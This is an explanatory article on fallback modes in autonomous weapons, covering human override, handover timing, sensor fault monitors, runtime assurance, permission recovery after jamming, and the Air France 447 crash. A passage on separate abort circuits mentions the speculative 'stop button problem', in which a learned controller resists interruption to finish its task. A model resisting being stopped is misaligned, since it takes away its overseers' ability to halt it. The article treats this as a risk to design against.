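# Fallback control in robotic weapons: human override, sensor failure and lost contact

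## What a fallback mode is and what a handover needs

A *fallback mode* is a reduced way of operating that a machine enters when a person rejects its normal mode, a fault interrupts that mode, or continuing is no longer safe. Many weapons that aim, move or fire by themselves have at least one. A shipboard missile system may go back to manual aiming when its radar loses the target, and an uncrewed aircraft may fly to an emergency airfield when its radio link fails. Some fallbacks give a person more to do, while others shut functions down without involving anyone. Armed forces often automate a weapon because people react too slowly for the job, so falling back to a person tends to bring back that delay when time is shortest. Such a handover works only if the person receiving control has the time, information and means to use it.

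A British frigate failed that test on 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War. HMS Broadsword and the destroyer HMS Coventry were patrolling north of Pebble Island to catch Argentine jets on their way to the British landings at San Carlos. Broadsword carried Sea Wolf, a short-range missile system that automatically tracked and engaged targets. According to HMS Coventry's *25th May 1982*, a history page written from the destroyer's side, two Skyhawk jets flew in low, so close together that Broadsword's radar showed them as one contact, a known weakness of that radar. Sea Wolf locked on, but then one jet crossed in front of the other to widen the gap. The contact split in two, the system lost its lock, and the launcher swung back to its stowed position. The crew tried to direct it at the two new targets but ran out of time, which left them with one 40 mm gun and some machine guns. A bomb bounced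 off the sea, came up through the flight deck, tore the nose off the ship's helicopter and fell into the water.

In those seconds the crew formally controlled Sea Wolf, but in practice nobody did, because the automatic system had disengaged before the crew had taken over. A shorter account on the same HMS Coventry site puts the split just before the missile was ready to fire, about as late as such a failure can come. Two Sea Harrier fighters might have provided another defence, but they were still some distance to the east, and their controllers put them into an orbit because Broadsword was confident that Sea Wolf could deal with the raid.

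### Two ways into a fallback

Broadsword's crew got control because of a fault, which is one of the two triggers for a fallback. The other is a person's request. An *override* is a human command that replaces or stops what the automatic system is doing, and an *abort* is an override that calls off an attack already under way. The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) recommends a way to take manual control and a separate abort function that is independent of any AI software and may need its own command pathway. A separate pathway guards against *common-cause failure*, in which one event disables several supposedly independent parts at once. If the abort command runs through the same computer as the fault it has to stop, the fault could disable it too. The guide recommends that operators have both functions where "appropriate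 and feasible", and acknowledges that in some situations nobody will be able to take over.

To trigger a fallback when something is faulty, the machine needs a *monitor*, a component that checks sensors or behaviour and triggers a change of mode when a limit is crossed. The machine may then enter *degraded mode*, in which it operates with some functions withdrawn because a sensor, link or component is faulty, or it may request help. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) collects 361 requirements from 14 sources, including standards from NASA, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the standards body ISO. Under one of the NASA requirements, a robot that exceeds its safety threshold must either take protective action, such as a protective stop, or request that the operator safely take control.

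Someone who triggers the fallback by overriding the machine has already noticed something and formed a view of it, so they have done much of the thinking before they send the command. A fault, however, can trigger it while the person is looking elsewhere, and can come at a bad moment. For example, the manoeuvre that broke Broadsword's lock was part of the attack.

Neither trigger is reliable by itself. A monitor detects only what its designers thought to measure, and a person overrides only what looks wrong. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes people less likely to override when they should. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes an extreme case described by a US delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons, in which an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve each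 strike the weapon recommends has control over it but exercises little judgment. Operators can also experience *mode confusion*, a mistaken belief about which mode the system is in and what it will do next. They may then override a machine that was doing the right thing, or wait for an action that will never come. The usual remedy is to notify the operator of every mode change in a safety-critical function, and Mavridou and colleagues found ten requirements of that kind in their collection.

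### Where a fallback can lead

The fallback that demands the most of a person is full manual operation, in which someone steers and fires the weapon. A less demanding one leaves searching and aiming to the machine but requires a person to approve each *engagement*, the use of force against a selected target, before it happens. This arrangement is called having a *human in the loop*. With a *human on the loop*, the weapon can engage by itself while a person watches and can stop it (US policy calls this operator-supervised). Switching from on the loop to in the loop is a natural fallback when a weapon's sensors may be unreliable. But the Department of Defense counts approving a set of targets in advance as human-in-the-loop operation, along with approving them in real time, and a fallback that relies on a list approved an hour earlier adds no new human judgment.

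In the remaining fallback modes, the weapon acts without the person. It can hold fire, stop, return to base or destroy itself. These are candidates for a *safe state*, the condition that designers intend a system to enter when it can neither continue nor hand over. The Department of Defense guide contains two definitions of the term that do not quite agree. Its glossary defines a safe state as one in which the system can do no harm to humans or other entities. Its main text defines it as one that poses an acceptable level of risk for the mode and environment, so "weapons armed" is unsafe in storage but safe during an engagement, "except to the enemy". The second definition is the usable one, but it means that no state is safe in itself and that someone has to decide in advance whose risk counts.

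Holding fire can leave a ship exposed, even though it is usually the cautious choice for a weapon that attacks. Shortly after the first attack on Broadsword, a second pair of Skyhawks came in, and the ship's Sea Wolf missile system locked on again. Coventry, turning hard to meet the attack, crossed the line of fire. The tracker lost its lock, and Broadsword could not shoot for fear of hitting her. Holding fire protected Coventry from a British missile but left her open to Argentine bombs. Three hit her, and nineteen of her crew died. As of the Royal Navy's *Anniversary of Black Tuesday* (2021), she was the last warship the navy had lost to enemy action.

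Stopping is harder still for anything in the air. A ground vehicle can brake and a factory robot can freeze, which makes protective stops easy to specify in industrial standards. A missile in flight has fuel, speed and a warhead, and it will come down somewhere. Even a *loitering munition*, an expendable flying weapon that can wait over an area before it attacks, can only delay coming down until its fuel or battery runs low. The operator can send it to empty ground, disarm it or blow it up, but each option requires a place where wreckage or an unexploded warhead will do little damage. For this reason, the Department of Defense recommends that planners choose alternative recovery points along the route, including zones for self-destruction, and check them against the energy left on board. Some weapons allow no such choice after launch. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*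 (2019), a former US Navy fighter pilot and professor of robotics points out that fire-and-forget missiles are beyond human control in real time, while weapons that send back pictures until impact give the pilot a short time to shift the aim point or steer the weapon off the target.

Control can also pass from the operator to the machine. This happens during *lost link*, when the radio or satellite connection between an uncrewed system and its operator fails. The Global Hawk, a large US surveillance drone, then lands itself at an emergency airfield, as the same pilot notes. That is a sensible design for an unarmed aircraft, but an armed one also needs a rule about its targets. Under the Department of Defense guide, a weapon that loses communications should select only targets that a human chose beforehand, and earlier approvals should expire after a time that suits the mission. If the software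 that classifies targets develops a fault, the guide says the weapon should alert the operator and engage nothing, not even targets on a list set beforehand. The stricter rule for software faults makes sense because they cast doubt on every identification, while a communications failure may only leave earlier identifications out of date.

### The time condition

When the fallback does lead to a person, the weapon needs a *handover*, the transfer of control from machine to person, from the first warning to the person's first effective action. The clock starts a little earlier, since the system must first detect the fault. For the handover to be of any use,

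fault detection + alert + regaining the picture + decision + command delay < time left to act.

To regain situational awareness, the person taking over has to work out what the system was doing, what is in the area now and which controls still work. Command delay is the time between the person's order and its effect, including the time a launcher takes to turn or a signal takes to reach a drone.

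In an example with invented numbers, a missile approaches a ship at 300 m/s and is 6 km away when the ship's automatic defence loses track of it. The crew must engage it by the time it is 2 km away, so they have 4,000 ÷ 300 = 13.3 s. The system takes 1 s to detect the fault and 1 s to raise the alarm, the operator takes 8 s to work out the situation again and 4 s to decide, and the command needs another 2 s to work. The total is 16 s, so even though the operator made no mistake and did not hesitate, the command takes effect 2.7 s too late, when the missile is 1.2 km away.

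If engineers eliminated all the machine's delays, the operator's 12 s would just fit in the time available. But a missile flying at 600 m/s leaves only 6.7 s. The operator alone needs nearly twice that, so no improvement in electronics can save the handover. Faster reflexes would hardly help either. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* puts the lag between seeing a problem and acting on it at about half a second, even for someone paying perfect attention, compared with the 8 s needed to understand the situation again. That 8 s is a placeholder for a figure that experiments on pilots can measure, but the timescale of the example is plausible. By HMS Coventry's account, 16 seconds passed between the destroyer's last missile launch and the moment the leading Skyhawk opened fire on her. In that time a faulty sight pointed her main gun into the sea and a 20 mm cannon jammed.

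One remedy is to warn the operator earlier. The requirements that Mavridou and colleagues collected include an early warning of pending failure, timed by an estimate of how long the user needs to adjust. In the example, the warning sequence would have to begin when the missile was at least 6.8 km away. Early warning works when a sensor deteriorates gradually, but not when a radar contact splits in an instant. The Department of Defense has a stricter rule for transfers between two control stations, under which the operator giving up control keeps it until the other side confirms that it has all the data it needs. A faulty machine often cannot meet that standard because the part that should keep control has failed. Safety features can also add to the time the operator needs. The department's guide describes an abort switch that requires two separate actions in a fixed order to prevent accidents,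 and calls for an interface good enough that the operator can complete both in time.

The former pilot in Technology and Society draws the more radical conclusion that the human control worth having is the decision made beforehand about which targets to attack and under what conditions, backed by proof that the weapon performs better than people would. The pilot's reason is that time pressure, stress and poor information make last-moment decisions too error-prone. Firlej and Taeihagh would call that proof a form of indirect control, which means justified trust in the system's performance, while direct control means someone can override it. The argument is strong when only a few seconds remain, but weaker for a weapon that circles for half an hour, because civilians can arrive after the decision and a person watching may have ample time to call the attack off. The time condition has to be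 worked out for each weapon and each kind of failure.

### How present the person is

The longest term in the sum depends heavily on what the person was doing when the alarm came. Someone on the spot may be distracted. A pilot releasing a weapon, for example, already has to keep the aircraft in position and look out for enemy missiles, and a handover adds to that work. Someone watching several systems must first find out which one needs help, and others may go unwatched in the meantime. A remote operator sees only what the sensors and the link deliver. Distance removes the physical danger, but the former pilot argues that the decision biases and the shortage of time remain.

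A remote operator sees an image that is already out of date, and the operator's command takes more time to reach the weapon. If the delay is one second each way, a target moving at 300 m/s travels 600 m between the capture of the image and the arrival of the command, even if the operator responds instantly. While the connection is down, the operator can't respond at all, so the weapon does whatever someone chose for it before contact was lost.

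Machines usually have little information about which of these conditions applies. Only 9 of the 361 requirements collected by Mavridou and colleagues concern monitoring the human's performance. All five specialists they interviewed considered such monitoring essential but difficult, since a person's understanding is much harder to measure than physical performance. A system may therefore hand over control to someone who is not ready, so it needs a safe state in case the transfer fails. The cases below are ordered roughly by how close the person is to the machine, from pilots in their own cockpits to crews beside missile batteries and automatic guns, operators of distant vehicles, and loitering munitions that nobody may be able to reach.

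## How a weapon detects a failed sensor and changes mode

A handover begins only when the monitor detects a fault. If the monitor misses a fault, the weapon keeps operating on false information, and if it reacts to a fault that isn't there, it interrupts a person or withdraws a function for no reason. With a given set of sensors, designers usually can't reduce one of these errors without increasing the other. Armed forces seldom publish the fault logic of their weapons, but open-source drone autopilots use the same basic methods and document them in detail.

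### Self-tests, voting and prediction

In the simplest check, a self-test, a component runs a known routine when it starts up and reports whether the result was correct. It then sends a regular signal, called a heartbeat, for as long as it is running. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on keeping complex control systems safe, pairs the heartbeat with "reasonableness checks", which reject any value outside a sensible range. PX4, an open-source autopilot for drones, stops using a satellite receiver that has sent nothing for 2 seconds. These checks detect a sensor that has stopped working or produces nonsense, but they miss an altimeter that reads 900 m at a height of 600 m, because 900 m is a plausible altitude.

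To catch that error, the machine must compare the reading with another source, such as a second altimeter. If two altimeters disagree, the machine can't tell from them alone which is wrong. With three, it can use the majority or middle value and ignore the outlier. PX4 can also compare combinations of sensors. On a drone with two motion sensors and two compasses, it can run four navigation estimates at once, one for each pairing, and select the one whose data are most consistent. By default, it runs only one estimate, which according to the documentation protects against lost data but not against data too inaccurate for the software to compensate for.

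Suppose that each of three sensors has a 1% chance of failing during a mission, and that the vote fails if at least two of them do. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing the vote is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 0.03%, more than thirty times better than a single sensor. But the three may share a power supply, a software error or the weather. Ice can block several speed probes at once, as it did on Air France flight 447. Engineers describe this with the *beta factor*, the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause which disables the whole group. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) puts generic beta factors at roughly 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment, and higher where the components share their environment, design or maintenance. With a beta factor of 10%, each sensor's 1% splits into 0.1% from shared causes and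 0.9% from independent ones, and the vote fails with probability

0.001 + 0.999 × (3 × 0.009² × 0.991 + 0.009³) ≈ 0.0012.

A majority vote among three sensors therefore fails in about 0.12% of missions, four times the earlier figure, mostly because of shared causes. Adding two more sensors would lower the rate only to about 0.10%, since whatever disables three sensors at once will probably disable five. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which applies this arithmetic to majority votes among AI models, points out that the component that counts the votes can also fail, and that adding voters does not reduce that risk. If the counter fails in 0.1% of missions, the total for three sensors rises to about 0.22%.

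The machine can also compare a reading with a prediction. From its last position and the output of its motion sensors, a drone's navigation software calculates where the drone ought to be now, and then subtracts this from the position that the satellite receiver reports. The difference is the *residual*. Whether a residual of 20 m is alarming depends on how accurate the prediction and the receiver normally are, so the software scales it. The normalised squared residual is

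ε = rᵀ S⁻¹ r,

where r is the list of differences (one for each quantity measured) and S is a matrix that describes how large those differences should normally be and how they vary together. For a single quantity this is the squared residual divided by its expected variance. If the sensor is healthy and the errors follow a bell curve, ε has a known distribution, the chi-square distribution, as *Invariant Extended Kalman Filtering Using Two Position Receivers for Extended Pose Estimation* (2021) sets out. The designer decides what share of healthy readings should pass and looks up the matching threshold. *Recursive Distributed Collaborative Aided Inertial Navigation* (2024) uses 99.7% as an example, which gives a threshold of about 8.8 for one quantity and 11.6 for two.

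For example, if the prediction is typically off by 3 m and the receiver by 4 m, the expected spread of the residual is √(3² + 4²) = 5 m. A residual of 12 m gives ε = 12² ÷ 5² = 5.8, so the software uses the reading. A residual of 20 m gives 16, so the software rejects the reading. The test becomes more lenient the longer the drone flies without satellite data, because the prediction becomes less accurate. After some time the prediction may be off by 12 m, which raises the expected spread to 12.6 m. The same 20 m residual then gives only 2.5, and the software accepts the reading.

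A 99.7% threshold also rejects 3 in every 1,000 healthy readings. At ten readings a second, that is a false rejection about every 33 seconds, which is far too often to change mode each time. The remedy is to wait for more evidence. *A Safety Constrained Control Framework for UAVs in GPS Denied Environment* (2019) accumulates the test results over time, which reduces the effect of noise. The open-source autopilot ArduPilot measures how far its compass, position and velocity data differ from its predictions. According to ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe*, the software reacts only when two of these three measures stay above a threshold for one second. It then sounds an alarm and alerts the ground station. By default, it also begins to land the drone if the drone was flying itself by satellite navigation. The pilot can still steer during the descent, or switch to a manual mode and fly home. A pilot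 who was already flying by hand keeps control, but can't select the autonomous modes until the fault clears.

Raising the threshold lets a drone with a faulty compass fly further off course before it lands, but lowering it may cause a healthy drone to start landing in the middle of a sharp manoeuvre.

### Plausible errors and learned image recognition

A sensor whose readings are wrong but plausible passes its self-test and stays within range. If the error grows slowly, it can also go undetected when the software compares the readings with its predictions. Each reading differs only slightly from the one before, so the software accepts it and uses it to update the estimate behind its next prediction. After a few minutes, sensor and prediction may agree closely and both be wrong. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots that use AI, calls gradual faults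 particularly difficult because the output remains plausible while accuracy and safety margins shrink.

Even an obvious disagreement between a sensor's reading and the software's prediction does not show which is wrong, because predictions also drift. If a drone running PX4 relies on a range finder for its height and the readings contradict the prediction for 5 seconds, the software adopts the range finder's value, unless it has another source of height, in which case it declares the range finder faulty. At start-up, PX4 has no earlier estimate to compare with, so it can't detect false satellite data, and the operator has to notice that the map shows the drone in the wrong place.

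Image recognition is harder to check than navigation. A drone's position can be usefully predicted because physics limits how far it can move in a tenth of a second, but no comparable law predicts whether the next object in view will be a tank or a tractor. A learned classifier is software that has learned from example images to sort objects into categories. It will usually assign one of its categories even to an object unlike anything in those examples, so the label can be wrong even when the camera is working properly and the picture is sharp.

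The classifier can also become less reliable while every component works as designed, so a self-test would not detect the problem. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes how accuracy falls as conditions diverge from the data on which developers trained and tested the software. In a long war the surroundings change, and the uniforms by which the software recognises combatants may change too.

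Voting doesn't help much if the voters are copies of the same classifier, because they tend to make the same mistake on the same picture. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) note in *Synergistic Simplex* that redundant computers remain vulnerable to the correlated faults and design faults common in learned components. In the earlier example, a beta factor of 50% would raise the failure rate of the vote to about 0.5%, and a factor of 100% would raise it to 1%, the same as for one sensor. Designers can combine different kinds of sensor, such as a camera and a laser scanner, but *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that even these may share a clock, a processor, a power supply or training data.

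The software can also estimate its own uncertainty, or measure how far an image departs from its training examples. According to Bansal and colleagues, such estimates can flag unreliable outputs but don't provide firm guarantees. Because the software can assign high confidence to a wrong answer, the estimates are better grounds for withdrawing permission to engage than for granting it. Low confidence is a reason to ask a person or hold fire.

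### False alarms and trust

Suppose a fault occurs in 1 of every 1,000 missions, and the monitor detects 99% of faults and raises a false alarm in 1% of healthy missions. In 100,000 missions, it would detect 99 of the 100 faults and raise 999 false alarms in the other 99,900 missions. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, would be real.

A monitor that caught every fault would barely change the share of alarms that are real, because false alarms come from the many missions in which nothing is wrong. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise that share to about half. If more reliable sensors reduced faults to 1 in 10,000 missions and the monitor stayed the same, the share would fall to about 1%.

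If every alarm starts a handover, the operator in the original example goes through ten needless handovers for each necessary one. Hobbs and colleagues note that people tend to assume at first that a machine is perfect, then lose trust quickly once it makes mistakes. They describe the experience with Auto GCAS, which takes control of an F-16 fighter and pulls it up when it is about to hit the ground. In a psychological study of the system, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off and so lose its protection when they needed it. An operator may also leave an unreliable alarm on but respond to it more slowly. That is harder for a commander to notice, and it lengthens what was already the longest part of the handover.

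The engineers who developed Auto GCAS tried to avoid this by finding out when pilots themselves would act. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The engineers used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds. If the system intervenes only when less than 1.5 seconds remain before a collision becomes unavoidable, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so the intervention does not count as a nuisance. The engineers ranked "prevent collisions" third among the system's requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Being open about the system's errors also seems to have helped, as test pilots trusted it more once they knew that it was 98% reliable.

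The acceptable number of false alarms depends on their consequences. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS with lift doors, where a needless stop matters little because people can take the stairs. A false alarm that makes a drone circling over a town hold fire for a minute is usually acceptable, but one that stops a ship's defensive gun for that long is not when a missile is 13 seconds away.

### Runtime assurance

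Better sensor monitoring does not remove errors in the software that uses the sensors. Engineers can't test a learned controller in every situation it might meet, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that checks at the design stage, however extensive, cannot guarantee that it will behave only in ways its designers foresaw. *Runtime assurance* limits the damage while the system is running. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which Bansal and colleagues credit to Lui Sha, one of their co-authors. It pairs a complex, high-performance controller with a less capable backup that is simple enough for engineers to verify. A monitor watches the state of the system and switches to the backup when the complex controller is about to put the system in an unsafe state. *Certified Control* (2021) describes how the Boeing 777 runs a sophisticated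 flight controller alongside a second one, based on the control laws of the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design.

The monitor has to switch before anything has gone wrong. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything, but no backup can save it. A state is safe only if the backup could take over at that moment and keep the system within its limits from then on. For an armed ground vehicle that must not cross a boundary, the backup is the brake, and the monitor must switch while the distance to the boundary is still at least

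speed × switching delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration).

At 10 m/s, with a half-second delay and a deceleration of 5 m/s², the stopping distance is 5 m during the delay plus 10 m while braking, or 15 m. At 20 m/s it is 50 m.

Auto GCAS follows the same design, with the pilot as the complex controller. Hobbs and colleagues report that in May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. His instructor, flying nearby, ordered him three times over the radio to recover. During the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The instructor's calls could not help because the only person with access to the controls was unconscious. The backup needed a single manoeuvre, which pilots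 knew from their training.

The backup for a weapon that selects targets is harder to build. Bansal and colleagues describe an earlier system, Perception Simplex, that protects a self-driving car against obstacles its learned software has missed. Its backup uses a laser scanner and a conventional algorithm. Engineers have proved how tall an obstacle must be at each distance for the backup to be certain to detect it, and from that they can derive a safe maximum speed. But the proof covers only detecting an obstacle, not identifying it, and the backup can only stop the car.

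A weapon's monitor could likewise run a few simple checks and hold fire if, for example, the aim point lies outside an approved area or the permitted time has expired. No equally simple and verifiable program exists for deciding whether the person in the picture is a combatant. Runtime assurance can therefore put firm limits on where and when a weapon fires, but offers much less protection against firing at the wrong person within those limits.

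Researchers have tried to make the design less restrictive. In *Synergistic Simplex*, the safety layer first reports which limit the learned controller has broken and requests a new plan. It overrides the controller only if that plan also fails. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) drops the requirement to verify the backup in advance and relies on checks during operation. In its simulations, neural networks provably kept groups of F-16s from colliding even though the controllers occasionally issued unsafe commands. Both methods let designers safely use a wider range of software, but still require a precise definition of "unsafe", which is easy to write for collisions but not for attacks on civilians.

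### Keeping the override path separate

Bansal and colleagues note that safety standards normally forbid the safety layer from using information from learned software, because a fault in the software could then spread to the layer meant to catch it. The same reasoning favours a separate pathway for a person's abort command. Suppose the targeting computer fails in 1% of missions and a separate abort circuit also fails in 1%. If the failures are independent, both happen together in about 0.01% of missions. If the abort command runs through the computer instead, both may fail together in as many as 1% of missions.

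A fully separate abort has its own receiver, processor and power supply, and a physical means of acting, such as a relay that cuts the firing circuit. A second button on the same screen adds nothing if both buttons depend on the same software. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends keeping a robot's local force and collision protection independent of the model that plans its tasks, and giving that model no direct power to override it. A separate abort also offers some protection against a more speculative risk, that a learned controller might resist interruption because stopping would keep it from completing its task. Colijn and Podar call this the "stop button problem".

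Designers need to decide what happens if the monitor itself fails. Hobbs and colleagues point out that if Auto GCAS acted on a faulty navigation unit, it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore doesn't intervene when a component it depends on has failed, and the pilot can interrupt any recovery. A monitor that exists to prevent wrongful firing shouldn't default to inaction, because the weapon could then fire unchecked. The firing circuit should require a continuous signal from the monitor, so that the weapon holds fire if the signal stops. On a ship under attack, however, a broken monitor would also stop the weapon from defending the ship, so the crew needs a way to bypass the monitor that is hard to use by accident.

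### Getting permissions back

A system in a fallback mode needs a rule for leaving it. Suppose a monitor disables a function when a test value rises above 1 and restores it when the value falls below 1. If the readings are 0.98, 1.03, 0.97 and 1.02, the mode changes three times. Hobbs and colleagues call this chatter and warn that it can wear out moving parts and interrupt other equipment. It can also cause mode confusion, because the operator gets an alert at each change.

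Engineers prevent chatter with *hysteresis*, which means using a stricter limit for return than for withdrawal. The monitor in the example might withdraw the function above 1 and restore it only below 0.7. The rule can also require a set time or a specific event. Auto GCAS continues its pull-up until the aircraft is on a course clear of the ground, and other systems stay in the backup mode until a person resets them. By default, PX4 uses satellite data only after they have met its quality standards for 10 seconds. If PX4 has rejected a range finder because something seems to be blocking its view of the ground, it uses the sensor again only after at least a second of consistent readings while the drone climbs or descends at 0.5 m/s or more. The drone has to be climbing or descending because a blocked range finder can give a constant reading, which is what the software predicts during a hover.

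In 2026 Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, proposed a similar rule for a weapon's permissions. His example is a loitering munition that commanders have approved to attack within certain limits. It loses its radio link, its satellite navigation becomes unreliable and smoke or decoys obscure its view, so the software correctly withdraws its permission to engage. Then a single good position fix arrives, or the sensors follow a target steadily for a few seconds. If the software restores permission as readily as it withdraws it, the weapon can attack on very little evidence.

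Oktenli's rule is "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." Permission should return only when good evidence has persisted, an independent source has confirmed it, an operator has given fresh approval, or some combination of these. The new permission should lapse if the target track, navigation data or software version it was based on changes before the weapon fires. He sets no universal waiting time, because a short-range defence facing a mass attack needs a different rule from a munition flying near civilians.

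Withdrawing permission "immediately" still has to mean immediately after a fault is confirmed. In the earlier example, a healthy sensor failed its test by chance about once every 33 seconds. If each failure withdrew permission, and restoring it took 30 seconds of unbroken good readings, a weapon with no faults would be without permission about 60% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. Slower recovery means each false alarm leaves the weapon without permission for longer, so Oktenli's rule needs a monitor with fewer false alarms than a rule that restores permission quickly.

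Oktenli raises the objection that an enemy who knows that jamming narrows a weapon's permissions will jam continuously to create a safe zone. He replies that enemies attack sensors and links anyway, and that a weapon that keeps full permissions on poor evidence has not defeated the jamming but "simply converts uncertainty into permission". He would have planners decide before the mission what the weapon may still do in degraded mode. It might lose permission to engage but continue to navigate, follow a target, relay data or return to a set area. It might still attack certain kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agreed. He adds that quick recovery also has a military drawback, because it would give the enemy some influence over when the weapon may fire.

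His reply is convincing for an attacking weapon near civilians, where a missed opportunity does less harm than a strike on the wrong people. It is less convincing for a ship's defensive gun, which gains little from being allowed to track a missile it is not allowed to shoot. Oktenli's allowance for different rules covers that case in principle, but whoever writes the rule for each weapon still has to make the hard choice. Commanders who expect heavy jamming will have a strong reason to keep as many permissions as possible in degraded mode.

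### When the sensors and the radio link fail together

If an uncrewed weapon's sensors fail, the natural fallback is to ask the operator, which requires a radio link. Suppose the link works 95% of the time and the sensors become unreliable in 5% of missions. If the two problems were independent, they would occur together in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of missions. But jamming can affect both the sensors and the link. If jamming means that the link works only 40% of the time when the sensors are unreliable, the two problems occur together in 0.05 × 0.6 = 3% of missions, twelve times as many.

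The 95% figure is still correct as an average. In this example, the link works about 98% of the time when the sensors are healthy and the operator has least to do. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) argues that average performance is a poor guide when the stakes are high, because rare conditions in which several things fail together can cause most of the harm. A designer therefore needs to know how likely the link is to work when the sensors have failed, which can't be measured by tests that disable one component at a time.

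A successful handover requires both a working link and an operator who regains situational awareness and acts in time. If the operator of this weapon does so in half the cases where the link works, the handover succeeds after only 20% of sensor failures. In the other 80%, the outcome depends on what the weapon does by itself, so its safe state will matter more often than the operator. A pilot on board does not need the link, but may have to take over using instruments that depend on the same failed sensors as the autopilot.

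## Pilots who take back control: Air France 447 and the X-62A

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 airliner flying as Air France 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic less than five minutes after its autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. A cockpit should be the best place for a person to take over after a sensor failure, because a pilot on board can feel the aircraft move and has every control within reach.

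Air France 447 was a civilian airliner, but investigators published a second-by-second account of its crash, which armed forces seldom do when a weapon fails. Search teams took nearly two years to recover the flight recorders from the sea floor. The recorders held about 1,300 kinds of measurement and two hours of cockpit sound. France's air accident investigators, the BEA, asked a group of pilots, a doctor and a specialist in cognitive science to work out why the crew had acted as they did, and published the final report in July 2012. According to the report, the crew was qualified, the aircraft was airworthy and the sensor fault lasted about a minute.

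### Four and a half minutes

An airliner measures its speed with pitot probes, small forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. The A330 has three sources of speed information, but that night the same ice crystals affected all the probes, causing what is known as a common-cause failure.

The aircraft had been in the air for more than three and a half hours and was cruising at 35,000 feet, in darkness and slight turbulence. The captain had left to rest about ten minutes earlier. Of the two co-pilots who remained, the one flying had 807 hours on this type of aircraft. His colleague, who was monitoring, had 4,479, but the captain had woken him less than twenty minutes before the failure. The BEA's report gives this sequence, counted here from the moment the autopilot disconnected:

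| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The autopilot disconnects, followed by the automatic thrust control. The flying pilot says "I have the controls". The aircraft rolls right, and he steers left and pulls the nose up. |
| 11 s | The monitoring pilot says "we've lost the speeds". |
| 31 s | The left speed display is correct again. The aircraft is at about 37,000 feet and climbing. |
| 46 s | A continuous stall warning begins. The flying pilot selects full thrust and pulls the nose up. |
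| about 60 s | All three speed displays agree again. The aircraft soon reaches its highest point, about 38,000 feet. |
| 92 s | The monitoring pilot takes control, and the flying pilot takes it back almost immediately. |
| 97 s | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. |
| 263 s | The recordings end. |

An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. Pilots learn in their first hours of training to recover by lowering the nose, but the flying pilot mostly held it up. The aircraft first climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute, losing speed until it could no longer hold its altitude.

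The crew came close to regaining control. The monitoring pilot noticed the climb and asked his colleague several times to descend. By 44 seconds the nose had come down to about 6 degrees, the aircraft had stopped rolling from side to side, and the wings' angle to the oncoming air was less than 5 degrees. Two seconds later the stall warning sounded, and the flying pilot pulled up again. About a minute after that, the wings' angle to the air exceeded 40 degrees. The BEA thought that by then only an extremely determined crew with a good understanding of the situation might have recovered.

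The original fault made the left speed display wrong for 29 seconds, the standby display for 54 and the right one for at most 61. The left display was correct again about 15 seconds before the continuous stall warning began. The speed readings became invalid again later in the descent, but this time because of the stall.

### What the crew could tell from the cockpit

As designed, the monitoring software compared the measured speeds, detected that they disagreed and disabled the functions that depended on them. In the A330's normal flight control mode, computers prevent the pilot from stalling the aircraft. Without reliable speeds, they switched to a degraded mode called *alternate law*, which in the version that applied here lacks that protection. In this mode, the aircraft's roll responded directly to the stick, but its pitch control worked much as before, and the nose would have stayed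 practically level without pilot input.

The central display showed the crew that they had lost the autopilot, automatic thrust and some protections, in messages that quickly replaced one another. No message gave the reason, which was that the measured speeds disagreed. One message showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which could suggest that the main danger was flying too fast.

The pilots could still see the angle of the nose and the engine settings, and the monitoring pilot worked out from his instruments that they were climbing. Air France had a procedure for unreliable speed readings, based on setting a suitable nose angle and thrust. Both pilots said that something was wrong with the speeds, but neither called for the procedure. The monitoring pilot kept reading the messages, as he had been trained to do, but learned little from them. He then switched the right-hand display to another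 data source just before the original source recovered, which prolonged the fault on his colleague's side.

The alarms made things worse. An alert for leaving the selected altitude sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds. At 42 seconds one of the pilots pressed an illuminated button, perhaps to silence the alert, but the correct button was the unlit one next to it. Two brief stall warnings at the start may also have made the later, continuous one less credible. The A330 did not directly display the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, and with the airspeed readings lost, the pilots had no visual signal specific to a stall to confirm the audible warning.

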